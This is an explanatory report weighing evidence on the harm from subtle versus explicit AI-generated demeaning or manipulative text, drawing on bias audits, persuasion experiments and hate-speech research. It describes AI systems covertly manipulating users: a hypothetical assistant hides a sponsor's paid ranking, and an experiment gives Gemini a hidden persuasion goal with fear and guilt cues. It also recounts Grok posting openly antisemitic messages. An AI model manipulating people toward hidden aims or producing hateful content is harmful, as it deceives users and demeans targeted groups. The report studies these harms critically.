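# How much harm subtle AI-generated offensive or manipulative text does

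## What counts as subtle, and what would show harm

People use large language models, the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, to write job references, compare products, draft opinions and talk through private troubles. The text these models produce is explicit, or overt, when it openly states an insult, threat or argument. It is subtle, or implicit, when readers have to infer the content that demeans or steers them. Researchers know more about explicit text. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 372 studies of language models and harmful content in *Guardians and Offenders* and found that most dealt with slurs, stereotypes and profanity, which are easier to label.

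Two invented cases show the difference between subtle and explicit text. In the first, a manager asks a chatbot for reference letters for two accountants with identical records. The man's letter describes his judgement and the audits he led, while the woman's describes only her warmth, generosity and pleasant company. An explicit version would state that women are bad with numbers. In the second, a shopper asks a retailer's assistant for a good kettle. The assistant lists three, putting a sponsor's kettle first with the fullest description, and doesn't disclose that the sponsor pays for the position. In an explicit version, the assistant would begin by telling the shopper that it is paid to sell that kettle.

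The letter has a basis in research. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023), an early audit of model-written reference letters, found that the models relied on gender stereotypes when the prompt included little information about the candidate.

### Demeaning and steering

Whether a text demeans someone is a separate question from whether it steers someone, though discussions of "harmful output" often merge the two. The kettle list steers the shopper without demeaning anyone. The letter demeans the accountant, and the only person it might steer is the employer who reads it.

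Derogation means presenting a person or group as worth less, with or without insulting words. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives an explicit example, "You are worthless and don't deserve to be here", and one that leaves the listener to infer the inferiority, "Someone of your background must find this task challenging". Psychologists call an everyday slight of the second kind a microaggression, a term with a contested history.

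Subtle text can be seriously offensive. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) cites a machine-written sentence that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. The sentence is as racist as any slur, though it contains no slur and names no group. Subtle derogation can also sound positive. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) count "glorifying" as a form of demeaning, in which the speaker reduces a group to one prominent and often flattering trait, such as bravery in adversity. The warmth in the accountant's letter fits that description. The boundary is also unclear, because a remark that one reader finds loaded may seem merely polite to another.

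Explicit steering states its aim and argues for it, while subtle steering works through order, emphasis, omission or wording. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) distinguishes a stated intent, such as helping or informing, from a hidden one, such as selling a more expensive product or keeping the user online.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing a belief, attitude or choice through communication. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits mental shortcuts and biases, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher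 Felix Simon (2026) contrasts persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, with manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them.

Real conversations mix the two. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Many definitions require it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists nagging, guilt trips and threats to sulk among the ordinary tactics, and people can usually tell when someone is threatening to sulk. So a chatbot that begs a user not to log off may be manipulating them openly. The kettle assistant is harder to classify. It uses covert persuasion, in which the persuader conceals their aim. Every sentence it writes may be true, and the shopper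 can inspect each reason but cannot see why the assistant chose those reasons and left out others. *The Hidden Puppet Master* would count this as manipulation, because the user never agreed to the sponsor's goal and has no cause to suspect it. A test based only on whether each statement is true would not, and legal definitions use different criteria again.

Neither label shows whether anyone is worse off. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, separate process harm from outcome harm. On their account, manipulation always does process harm because it is an attempt to bypass a person's capacity to deliberate. Outcome harm follows only if the attempt works and the result goes against the person's interests. Honest persuasion can also end badly. El-Sayed and colleagues give the hypothetical example of someone persuaded to feed a child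 a nutritious meal that contains an allergen nobody knew about.

### Four levels of evidence

Evidence that a subtle text does harm can come at four levels.

| Level | What a study has to find | The reference letter | The shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A model produces the text | Women's letters dwell on warmth and skip ability | The sponsor's kettle usually comes first |
| Reaction | Readers notice it or feel hurt | Women who read such letters feel belittled | Shoppers spot the slant and resent it |
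| Change | Beliefs, attitudes or behaviour shift | Employers rate the woman as less able | More shoppers choose the sponsor's kettle |
| Loss | Health, money, rights or safety suffer | She misses the job | Shoppers pay more for a worse kettle |

A study that only counts outputs is a prevalence audit. Audits require few resources, which helps explain why there are so many. Even as measures of prevalence, they don't always agree. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) ran ten audits on ten leading models, and the audits ranked the models differently.

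Two pairs of terms apply across the table. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, distinguish "experiential" from "pragmatic" harm, or, more plainly, felt from practical harm. Felt harm is the distress or offence that a person reports. Practical harm is a damaging change in what people believe or do, including how they treat others. The older pair, representational and allocational harm, concerns what a system gets wrong. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, call a harm allocational when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between social groups, and representational when it shows some groups in a less favourable light, demeans them or ignores that they exist. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, describe a borrower whom an algorithm wrongly marks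 as a credit risk. She still gets the loan and loses no money, but she may think less of herself.

Scholars disagree about where representational harm begins. Corvi and colleagues define it as entrenching a harmful social hierarchy, which they say happens as soon as a system generates the text. If they are right, an audit of how often a system produces such text already detects harm, but it can't measure how much, since each new stereotyped letter joins an enormous stock of stereotyped writing. Chien and Danks locate the harm in people's minds, as a change in thought or feeling that can lead to injury, so detecting it requires studying readers.

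Many researchers have skipped that step. Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 21% cited unfair allocation among their motives, but only four papers proposed a way to measure or reduce it. They also argue that representational harm matters in its own right, so a study should say which harm it measures. *Lost in Moderation* asserts that subtle hate speech "can be just as damaging" as the explicit kind. That may be true, but counting outputs can't support it, because it is a claim about the effects on readers and victims.

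Experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, found that more manipulative text did not reliably change people's views more. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning people over to a policy. One set of instructions also told the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and guilt. The other set left the cues out and told it not to deceive. In the policy conversations, cues appeared in 30.3% of replies under the first set and 8.8% under the second. Both versions moved opinions more than a set of information cards did, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions. In the investment task, however, the version told to use manipulative cues was better at strengthening leanings people already had. Maligning other groups was associated with more change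 of belief, while appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less.

Felt harm is also an unreliable guide to practical harm. Wang and colleagues showed 600 people pages of image-search errors, some of which matched gender stereotypes, and detected no resulting change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. In a separate group of 100, women rated the stereotyped errors as more personally harmful than neutral ones. The study used pictures rather than text, and the researchers suspect that practical effects build up too slowly for one survey to detect. Reports of hurt also need interpretation. Men tended to object when the system wrongly found lipstick on men, and Wang and colleagues argue that designers should give less weight to a complaint if it rests on hostility to people who break gender norms.

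Even if the text changes what someone thinks or does, that change may not cause a loss. The sponsor's kettle may be perfectly good, and the employer may rate the accountant slightly lower but still hire her.

### Reading the size of an effect

Two things are correlated when they tend to change together. The usual measure of correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. *Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses* (2024) notes that "communal" words in recommendation letters, which describe warmth and helpfulness, are correlated with worse hiring decisions for the candidate. This doesn't establish the cause. The words may put employers off, or referees may use them when they have little else to praise.

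A randomised experiment can separate such explanations. Suppose a researcher lets a coin decide which of 200 shoppers get a neutral assistant and which get the sponsored one. Chance alone sorts them, so the groups should differ in nothing else that matters, apart from luck. With 100 in each group, 40 choose the sponsor's kettle after the neutral assistant and 50 after the sponsored one. The effect is 10 percentage points, the plain difference between 40% and 50%. (An advertiser might prefer to call it a 25% increase, since 50 is a quarter more than 40.)

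Some outcomes are measured on a scale rather than as a yes or no. Suppose the shoppers also rate the brand from 0 to 100, and the average is 60 in the neutral group and 64 in the sponsored group. Whether 4 points is a lot depends on how much people's ratings vary anyway, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. If the SD is 20 points, about two thirds of ratings typically fall within 20 points of the average, and the effect is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2 SD. A random shopper from the sponsored group would then rate the brand higher than a random shopper from the neutral group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

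In a small sample, chance alone can produce a large gap. With 100 people per group, the 95% confidence interval around that 10-point gap (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about −4 to +24 points, so the true effect could be zero. With 1,000 people per group, the interval around the same gap would narrow to about 6 to 14. "No significant effect" can therefore mean that the effect is tiny or that the study was too small to detect it.

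Abdullah X (2026) used both measures in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* to test whether a model that holds a stereotype also acts on it. X asked eight models to spread 100 points over more and less prestigious schools and universities for a given Chilean surname. Seven of them gave clearly more points to the prestigious institutions for elite surnames than for common ones, and in Gemini 3.6 Flash the gap reached 62 points. The models then scored invented applicants whose records were identical except for the name. For five models, including Gemini, the surname's effect stayed within 0.10 SD in either direction, a margin X had set beforehand as too small to matter in practice. Llama 4 Maverick was the only model whose scores detectably favoured elite names, by 0.095 SD, and it had the smallest point gap of the seven. Across all eight models, association and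 decision correlated at r = 0.201, but eight models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

### From one reader to the total

The total harm from a kind of text depends on how many people it reaches, how much each exposure changes them, how bad the change is, how long it lasts, and whether people can notice the influence and resist it. If a million shoppers use the sponsored assistant, a 10-point effect means 100,000 extra sales of the sponsor's kettle. If each buyer ends up £5 worse off, they lose £500,000 in total. A chatbot that talks 50 people out of taking their medicine reaches far fewer people but may well do more damage.

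Effects also vary in how long they last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which short conversations with a chatbot lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, an arguably beneficial change that was still present two months later.

An effect can be hard to detect in an experiment and still matter across a large audience. Among 100 million shoppers, a shift of a tenth of a percentage point yields 100,000 extra sales, yet an experiment would need nearly four million people in each group to detect it reliably. Chien and Danks argue similarly that a tiny drop in each person's likelihood of applying for a job can call for intervention once it adds up across a group. A null result therefore doesn't always rule out harm. But multiplying an effect that nobody has observed by a very large audience gives only a guess at the total.

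Subtlety could increase the total harm. A shopper who doesn't notice a sales pitch has no reason to be skeptical of it, and the accountant can't contest the letter that loses her the job if she never reads it. Text without telltale words also gets past filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the number of people who encounter AI-generated content each day in the hundreds of millions, and El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long conversations can influence people in steps too small to notice.

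Subtlety could just as well reduce the total harm. A hint may be too faint to notice, and an employer may read "warm" as praise. In the largest experiments on open political persuasion, Simon reports, conversations with chatbots moved people about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the models that used the most facts were the most persuasive. A model that only hints loses much of that persuasive power. A slight can hurt the person reading it only if they notice it, whereas a nudge tends to become less effective once its target notices it.

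## Openly hateful text as the standard of comparison

For about 16 hours in July 2025, Grok, a chatbot that publicly answers users on the social network X, posted openly antisemitic messages. It praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler", repeated antisemitic memes and generalised about people with Jewish surnames. Readers did not have to infer the hatred, which makes messages like these the obvious candidate for comparison with subtle text.

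xAI, the Elon Musk company that built Grok, blamed a software update of 7 July. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update restored discarded instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts on X. xAI said that this left the chatbot susceptible to extremist views in those posts, and that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Musk's own remarks are hard to reconcile with that account. In a 12 July post reproduced by Maginative, he said he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through Grok's standing instructions, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Outsiders can't determine the cause because, as The Decoder points out, xAI publishes those instructions but very little about Grok's training.

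xAI deleted posts, took the chatbot offline for a time, removed the old code and published the new instructions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), Grok's account announced that xAI had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Turkey banned Grok that week, though the reason was that it had insulted the country's president.

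All of this shows what was posted and how the public reacted. There seems to be no published study of whether Jewish users felt less safe afterwards, whether anyone who read the posts thought worse of Jews, or whether anyone acted on them. Such a study would have been difficult to run because many people probably saw the posts in news reports that condemned them. The evidence that openly hateful text does harm therefore has to come from research on hate speech in general, in which people wrote nearly all the text. Hate speech here means communication that attacks or disparages people for characteristics such as religion, ethnicity or gender.

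### Getting used to hate

Psychologists have long suspected that people who see a lot of verbal abuse stop minding it and, as a result, think less of its victims. Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018) tested this in *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, using two national surveys, of 1,007 and 682 people, and an experiment with 76. In the experiment, people repeatedly exposed to offensive language ended up less sensitive to hate speech than the control group and more prejudiced against the people it targets. The study measured prejudice as social distance, which *How Verbal Aggression Transforms Into Prejudice*, a summary from the International Society for Research on Aggression (ISRA), explains as unwillingness to accept minority members in one's close environment.

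The experiment was small, and researchers disagree about what it found. In *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (2025), a review of 55 studies, Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues estimated the effect at −0.47 SD (95% interval −0.93 to −0.01) and interpreted it as a fall in the intention to discriminate. Soral and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. The disagreement might arise because high scores on the scale mean acceptance, but that is a guess. Whichever direction is right, the effect could be close to zero.

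In the surveys, Soral and colleagues found that people who met more hate speech were less sensitive to it, and that less sensitive people were more prejudiced. Madriaza and colleagues pooled the two surveys to estimate the overall link between exposure and the intention to discriminate. Their estimate was 0.15 SD, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.83, so the link could be substantial in either direction. The indirect path through lower sensitivity can exist without a detectable overall effect if something else offsets it. The surveys also can't rule out that prejudiced people spend more time where hate speech is common.

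In a later experiment from the same research circle, *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms*, Pluta, Mazurek and colleagues (2023) exposed people to about 15 minutes of hate speech, then scanned their brains while they considered stories of someone in pain. Activity fell in a region involved in working out what other people think and feel. This happened whether the person in pain was Polish or Arab, so the result looks more like a general numbing than a new hostility to one group. PsyPost (2023) notes that the participants were few and young, and varied little in politics or education. Weaker activity in one brain region also doesn't show that people would treat anyone worse.

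Slurs may have this effect even when the speaker means no harm. In an experiment described by PsyPost, some participants who heard reclaimed slurs (insults that members of the targeted group use about themselves) rated later hate speech as less offensive than people who heard neutral clips. They also became less accepting of gay people, for example as neighbours. The researchers found no significant desensitisation among liberal participants.

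Other studies suggest that exposure to hate does not numb people to it. In *Perceiving and Countering Hate* (2024), people who encountered online hate more often rated hateful posts as more hateful. *Hate speech and hate-based harassment in online games* surveyed adolescent players and found a weak correlation (0.15) between witnessing harassment and thinking hate speech is dangerous. Players who saw more of it were somewhat more likely to report it or call out the speaker, but also more likely to be toxic in return. These are correlations too, and people who take hate seriously may notice more of it. But if heavy exposure reliably dulled people's reactions, those who saw more hate should have rated it as less hateful or dangerous.

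### From posts to attacks

The best-known evidence on violence comes from Germany's refugee crisis. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) covers 3,335 anti-refugee incidents across 4,466 municipalities and 111 weeks. Most were damage to refugee homes, but 534 were assaults and 225 were arson. The paper uses two measures from the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD): the number of posts each week, nationwide, containing the word "Flüchtling" (refugee), and the share of each municipality's population active on the page. If Facebook helps to spread the hostility, attacks should rise most when these posts are frequent and in the places where many people see them.

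The study found this pattern. Two cities such as Bochum and Hannover differ by about one standard deviation in their use of the page. If the number of refugee posts went from one standard deviation below the weekly average to one above, attacks would rise more in the heavier-using city, and the extra rise would equal 35% of the average rate. The AfD's local vote share didn't explain the difference. The link held for arson, assault and property damage but not for incidents at demonstrations.

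Places with heavy Facebook use might still differ from others in unmeasured ways, so Müller and Schwarz studied internet outages. During 313 severe local outages, the link between posts and attacks disappeared, and attacks were about 70% below average. Results from eight nationwide Facebook outages were consistent with this. As a check, Müller and Schwarz replaced the real outages with 500 sets of randomly chosen fake ones, and 97% of those sets gave a weaker result.

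This is clever work and much better than a bare correlation, but the outage evidence is weaker than it sounds. At the average rate, 313 municipality-weeks would contain about two attacks, so the 70% drop reflects a difference of very few attacks. A broader measure of outages, covering more than 1,200 municipality-weeks, gave similar results. No one traced an attacker to a post. Müller and Schwarz say that social media spreads hostility that has other sources and doesn't create it "out of thin air".

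It is also unclear how much of the text was explicit. The researchers counted every post containing the word "refugee", having checked that the overwhelming majority of posts and comments agreed with the party. In one of their examples, the writer wonders whether the streams of refugees might be a plot to exterminate German genes. That is vile, but it contains no slur or threat, so a filter that looks for either would pass it. In the version published in 2021, they describe right-wing posts as narrower and more loaded than news reports, which also describes slanted text. So although people cite the study as evidence about open hate, it probably measured the effect of a mixture of open hate and subtler text.

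### What the studies show together

Madriaza and colleagues searched for studies up to December 2021, so their review predates ChatGPT. They expressed each effect in standard deviations. In the table, a plus sign means the outcome was higher among people exposed to hate.

| Outcome | Studies | People | Effect in SDs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative attitudes to the target group | 8 experiments | 1,803 | 0.41 (0.01 to 0.82) |
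| Negative stereotypes | 9 experiments | 1,932 | 0.28 (−0.02 to 0.59) |
| Trust between groups | 2 experiments | 248 | −0.31 (−0.56 to −0.06) |
| Depressive symptoms | 2 experiments | 187 | 1.11 (0.80 to 1.42) |
| Depressive symptoms | 5 surveys | 1,933 | 0.27 (0.01 to 0.53) |
| Satisfaction with life | 3 surveys | 1,809 | −0.19 (−0.28 to −0.09) |
| Violent behaviour | 2 surveys | 7,602 | 0.47 (0.33 to 0.61) |

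The evidence that hateful material changes attitudes is fragile. The estimated effect is 0.41 SD, which means that a random person who saw the material would be more negative than one who didn't about 60 times in 100. Leaving out one of the eight studies cuts the estimate to 0.19, with an interval that includes zero. Publication bias may also have inflated the estimate, because journals prefer positive findings and studies that found nothing may never have appeared. The reviewers used a standard correction that estimates how many such studies are missing and fills them in. It added four, and the effect on attitudes went from 0.41 to −0.11, with an interval from −0.55 to 0.32. The effect on stereotypes went from 0.28 to −0.02. But such corrections are unreliable with so few studies (the reviewers follow advice to have at least ten), so −0.11 isn't a reliable estimate either.

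The depression figure, by contrast, may be too large. It comes from two studies with 187 people in total, and one of the studies was a thesis that didn't fully randomise its participants. In the surveys, the effect is a quarter of that size. They also can't show whether the exposure or the depression came first, since unhappy people may spend more time online or dwell longer on what they find there. The link with life satisfaction is small but more consistent across studies.

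On hate crime, the review appears to contradict Müller and Schwarz, even though it lists them among its sources for this outcome. The pooled effect is −0.02 SD, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.06, and the reviewers conclude that online hate doesn't seem to affect hate crimes directly. Much of the conflict comes from measuring the effect in SDs. The 35% rise in Müller and Schwarz amounts to 0.013 extra attacks per 10,000 refugees in a week. Most municipalities have no attacks in most weeks and a few have several, so the SD of that rate is about 1, and the same rise is only about 0.013 SD, which would usually be read as no effect. SDs are a poor unit for rare and terrible events, and a pooled estimate near zero is compatible with a real increase in arson.

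Madriaza and colleagues write that exposure to hate has adverse impacts on individuals, communities and society. They may well be right, but their numbers support only the weaker claim that some targets and bystanders are probably worse off, by an unknown amount. *The State of Evidence in Digital Hate Research* (Matthes, Koban and colleagues, 2025) covers 206 earlier reviews of cyberbullying, hate speech and related abuse. Well over half concerned cyberbullying. Reviews of hate speech had little on offline behaviour, and researchers keep calling for more experiments and for studies that follow people over time. The benchmark for explicit text is therefore lower and less certain than the outrage over Grok would suggest. If an experiment found that subtle text moved attitudes by 0.2 SD, that effect would not clearly be smaller than the effect of explicit text.

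### Open and implied hostility side by side

The most direct comparison would be to show similar readers the same hostile message in either an open or an implied form and measure the effects. No published experiment seems to have done this with AI-generated hateful text, and one using human-written hateful text is also hard to find. A meta-analysis compares subtle with overt discrimination between people, but it covers how people are treated rather than what they read.

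*Investigating Reflexive Responses to Explicit and Implicit Forms of Social Exclusion* reports the closest experiment with a usable result, which took place in virtual reality. Actors shut each participant out of a group, either openly or by implication. Participants felt excluded in both cases, but open exclusion felt worse and produced more negative emotion. Skin and heart sensors, however, recorded stress responses to implied exclusion that were nearly as strong. Unlike with open exclusion, the strength of the response to implied exclusion was related to other aspects of participants' relationships and experiences, not to the event itself.

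If text worked the same way, subtle hostility would look milder in questionnaires than in readers' physical responses, and its effect would depend heavily on the reader. That is far from certain, because being left out by people in the room is different from reading a paragraph. A few minutes of stress is also not a lasting injury.

Loreth and Paffrath (2026), in *Independent and opposing effects of self-complexity and weight-based social identity threat*, used a design that would transfer quite easily to text. They asked 405 larger-bodied people in Germany to imagine sitting at a neighbourhood party. In the control version, someone at the next table glances over. In the implicit version, someone gazes at them while they eat, and in the explicit version, someone makes a clearly negative comment about how they eat. Participants then rated their anger, fear, shame, loneliness, self-esteem and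 depressive symptoms, among other things. Loreth and Paffrath mainly wanted to know whether people who see themselves in many ways, not only as larger-bodied, are better protected. Their first experiment hinted that they are, but a second, with 335 people, did not replicate this.

The three scenes show why subtle hostility is hard to test. The explicit scene contains an event that the control lacks, while the implicit scene differs from the control only in the length of a look and a plate of food. A participant could reasonably see no hostility in it. A researcher who makes the slight stronger to get a clear response is then testing something less subtle.

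### Why open hate is easier to study

Keywords help researchers identify openly hateful text. *Latent Hatred* (2021), a collection of labelled tweets, defines explicit hate for its annotators as using openly hateful expressions or offensive keywords, and implicit hate as a "more complex attack" made without them. Annotators had to pass a test that included naming a target the tweet didn't mention, and at a later stage annotators wrote out what each tweet implied. Untrained readers struggle more. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing* (2024), a study of people learning to answer hate online, participants widely recognised explicit hate, but 19 of them had trouble at first with implicit hate. After a lesson, 15 said they were surprised at how harmful implicit hate could be, though this reflects what the lesson taught them and isn't evidence of the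 harm itself.

People agree only partly on what counts as explicit hate. Matthes and colleagues found definitions of hate speech that ranged from microaggressions to mass incitement, and in *Perceiving and Countering Hate* people rated a post as more hateful when it attacked a group they belonged to. Still, a post that praises Hitler is fairly easy to classify.

The effects of openly hateful text are also easier to study because it tends to have a known date and target. xAI could identify to the hour the period when Grok made its worst posts, and researchers studying their effects would have known to start with Jewish users of X. Müller and Schwarz could match weeks of posts to weeks of attacks because both were dated and targeted the same group. If a model has always written slightly cooler references for women, there is no earlier period for comparison. The women may not know they were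 affected, and when an employer passes one of them over, there is no incident to record.

These advantages make harm from explicit text easier to detect, but that doesn't mean it is larger than harm from subtle text. Road deaths are easier to count than deaths from air pollution because each has a time, a place and a known victim, yet air pollution kills more people worldwide. Either kind of text could do more harm than the other.

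## The dispute over microaggressions between people

Claims that subtle AI text harms the people it demeans are usually based on research on slights between people. The idea is that slights too minor to complain about individually can add up to serious damage. Psychologists have disagreed for years about whether the damage is real and whether anyone has measured the slights.

Chester Pierce, a Harvard psychiatrist, coined the word "microaggression" in 1970 for the seemingly minor put-downs that Black Americans experienced, and described them as cumulative. The word entered mainstream psychology in 2007, when Derald Wing Sue and colleagues defined microaggressions as brief, commonplace indignities, intentional or not, that communicate racial slights. Lilienfeld tells this history in *Microaggressions* (2017) before criticising the research that followed.

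Sue and colleagues distinguished three kinds of microaggression. Microassaults are open and often deliberate, such as a slur or a swastika on someone's door. Microinsults demean by implication, as when a teacher ignores a minority student's raised hand. Microinvalidations dismiss a person's experience, as when a Black couple gets poor service in a restaurant and their white friends call them oversensitive for thinking race had anything to do with it. Recent definitions often leave out microassaults, which are explicit.

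Sue and colleagues argued that the two subtler kinds harm mental health more than slurs do, because they are ambiguous. A target who stays silent may grow resentful and invite more of the same, while one who objects may be called paranoid. This was a hypothesis, and Lilienfeld points out that even the three categories came from observation and reading, without systematic data.

How much the harm from slights accumulates depends on how fast people recover. Suppose a weekly slight lowers someone's wellbeing by one point each time. If half of any loss fades before the next slight, the total loss levels off near 2 points (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If nothing fades, it reaches 52 points after a year. People might also get used to slights or become more sensitive to them. Researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly to tell these possibilities apart, but most have measured them only once.

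### What the correlations can and can't show

*Not So Subtle* (Jones, Peddie and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis, is the usual evidence that subtle slights matter as much as open ones. It pooled 90 effect sizes linking discrimination to psychological health, physical health and work. Subtle and overt discrimination were linked about equally strongly to poor outcomes, and the researchers concluded that employers should take subtle discrimination at least as seriously as overt discrimination.

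That may be good advice, but a correlation depends on how much exposure varies between people as well as on how much each incident hurts. If an open insult did ten times as much harm as a subtle slight, but the number of slights varied ten times as much from person to person, the two correlations would be about equal. People who experience many slights probably experience more open insults too, so the correlation for each kind may partly reflect harm from the other. Jones and colleagues' result therefore applies to people's overall experience of each kind, and we can't use it to compare the harm of one subtle sentence with that of one slur.

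Not all studies find the two kinds equal, either. In *Microaggression and discrimination exposure on young adult anxiety, depression, and sleep*, the odds of anxiety symptoms were nearly the same for both, 42% higher among people who reported microaggressions and 46% higher among those who reported discrimination. For depressive symptoms the figures were 24% and 59%, and for disturbed sleep 27% and 54%. But the researchers asked only one question about each kind of exposure, and the links were stronger among white respondents than among Asian, Black or Hispanic ones, so it is hard to know what experiences the answers reflected.

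The largest body of evidence concerns racism of every kind, open and subtle. *Racism as a Determinant of Health* (Paradies, Ben and colleagues, 2015) combined 293 studies with a total of 309,687 participants. People who reported more racism tended to have worse mental health, with a correlation of −0.23. Squaring the correlation shows that about 5% of the variation in mental health is associated with variation in reported racism.

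Five per cent is small but not quite negligible. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, about 57 in 100 people who report more racism than the median also have worse mental health than the median, compared with about 43 in 100 of those who report less. The true link may be somewhat weaker. When Paradies and colleagues corrected for studies that probably went unpublished, by adding 47 hypothetical ones, the correlation fell to −0.18, or about 3% of the variation.

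About 90% of the articles they collected were cross-sectional, meaning that the researchers measured racism and health at the same time. As with the surveys on online hate, the depression may have come first and led people to notice, remember or report more racism. The same person also usually answers the questions about both racism and mental health, so a bleak outlook can affect both sets of answers.

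The physical measurements in the review hint at this problem. Reported racism had no correlation with blood pressure or hypertension across 24 studies (0.00), or with cholesterol across four. A single blood pressure reading in a clinic may be a poor measure of social stress, and Paradies and colleagues note that earlier reviews found a more consistent link when people wore a monitor through the day. But anyone who takes the mental health figure as proof of bodily damage has to explain why the review found no correlation with these physical measures.

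### What happens in experiments

Random assignment removes most of these doubts. *The Immediate Effect of Discrimination on Mental Health* (Emmer, Dorn and Mata, 2024) pooled 73 experiments with 12,097 participants. People who experienced discrimination in the experiment, or were led to think about it, had worse mental health afterwards than the comparison group, by 0.30 standard deviations (SD). At that effect size, a random person from the first group would be worse off than a random person from the comparison group about 58 times in 100. The effect was largest, at 0.66 SD, for outcomes such as anger and hostility.

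So discrimination can cause distress, at least briefly. The pooled figure covers both open and subtle discrimination, and the participants were mostly young, educated women. Emmer and colleagues think the figure is probably too low, because ethical rules limit how badly researchers can treat people in a laboratory. They write that the effects "likely accumulate over time", but experiments on immediate effects can't show that.

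In one of their comparisons, experiments that presented discrimination as pervasive, meaning frequent and present in many areas of life, had an effect of 0.55 SD, compared with 0.25 SD for those built around a single incident. This difference doesn't show that harm accumulates over years of slights, because the experiments can only change how common people believe discrimination to be. That belief may hurt in itself. If so, a sexist remark from a chatbot might hurt more when the user takes it as one more sign of what the world thinks of women, which would be a different process from accumulation.

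*Subtle Discrimination Overtakes Cognitive Resources and Undermines Performance* (Walker, Corrington and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment that bears most directly on subtle treatment. The researchers assigned 131 women to overt discrimination, subtle discrimination, both or neither, then gave them in-basket tasks, which simulate working through the papers on a manager's desk. Subtle discrimination significantly impaired performance, but overt discrimination did not. The researchers attribute this to the mental resources a target uses up trying to work out what happened after an ambiguous slight.

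Each of the four conditions had only about 33 women. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.7 SD. Comparing everyone who met subtle discrimination with everyone who didn't would lower that minimum to about 0.5 SD. Both figures are well above the 0.30 SD average in Emmer and colleagues' review, although that average concerns mental health, not office tasks. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the size of the effects they do detect.

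A finding that "subtle but not overt" discrimination lowered performance also doesn't show that subtle discrimination is more harmful. If subtle discrimination lowered performance by 0.5 SD and overt discrimination by 0.4 SD, with 33 women per group, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 0.02 to 0.98 and from about −0.08 to 0.88. Only the first result would be statistically significant, although the two effects would be practically the same. To show that subtle discrimination is worse, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects directly.

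The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker still. The mechanism draws on the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control and effortful thought use up a limited mental resource. In two large projects, published in 2016 and 2021, dozens of laboratories repeated depletion experiments and found average effects close to zero. Walker and colleagues report that depletion statistically accounted for the drop in performance, but the women's depletion was itself an outcome of the experiment, so something else could have caused both. The drop could be real even if the theory is wrong, because a woman who keeps wondering whether her interviewer has just insulted her may be distracted.

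### Who decides that a slight occurred

Lilienfeld argued that research on microaggressions rested on five assumptions with negligible support: that the concept was clear, that most minority people took such remarks badly, that the remarks reflected prejudice and aggression, that the targets' own reports were enough to identify microaggressions, and that the remarks damaged mental health. He did not deny that people make demeaning remarks or that subtle prejudice exists, but he wanted institutions to suspend microaggression training and stop circulating lists of forbidden phrases until better research existed.

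The psychologist Monnica Williams replied in an article with the same main title, *Microaggressions* (2019). She argued that the concept is well defined, and that research links microaggressions both to prejudice in the people who commit them and to worse mental health in their targets. In her view, Lilienfeld had considered the remarks without their context. "Where are you from?" stops being an ordinary question when the person being asked has spent years hearing that they don't belong.

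Lilienfeld's rejoinder, *Microaggression Research and Application* (Lilienfeld, 2019), focuses on what counts as a microaggression. Williams defines microaggressions as "deniable acts of racism", which makes them racist by definition, so whether they are racist can't be tested. She also suggested, for illustration, that a remark might count if 30% of the relevant group, or perhaps 25%, found it racially objectionable, and Lilienfeld asked why the threshold shouldn't be 10% or 5%.

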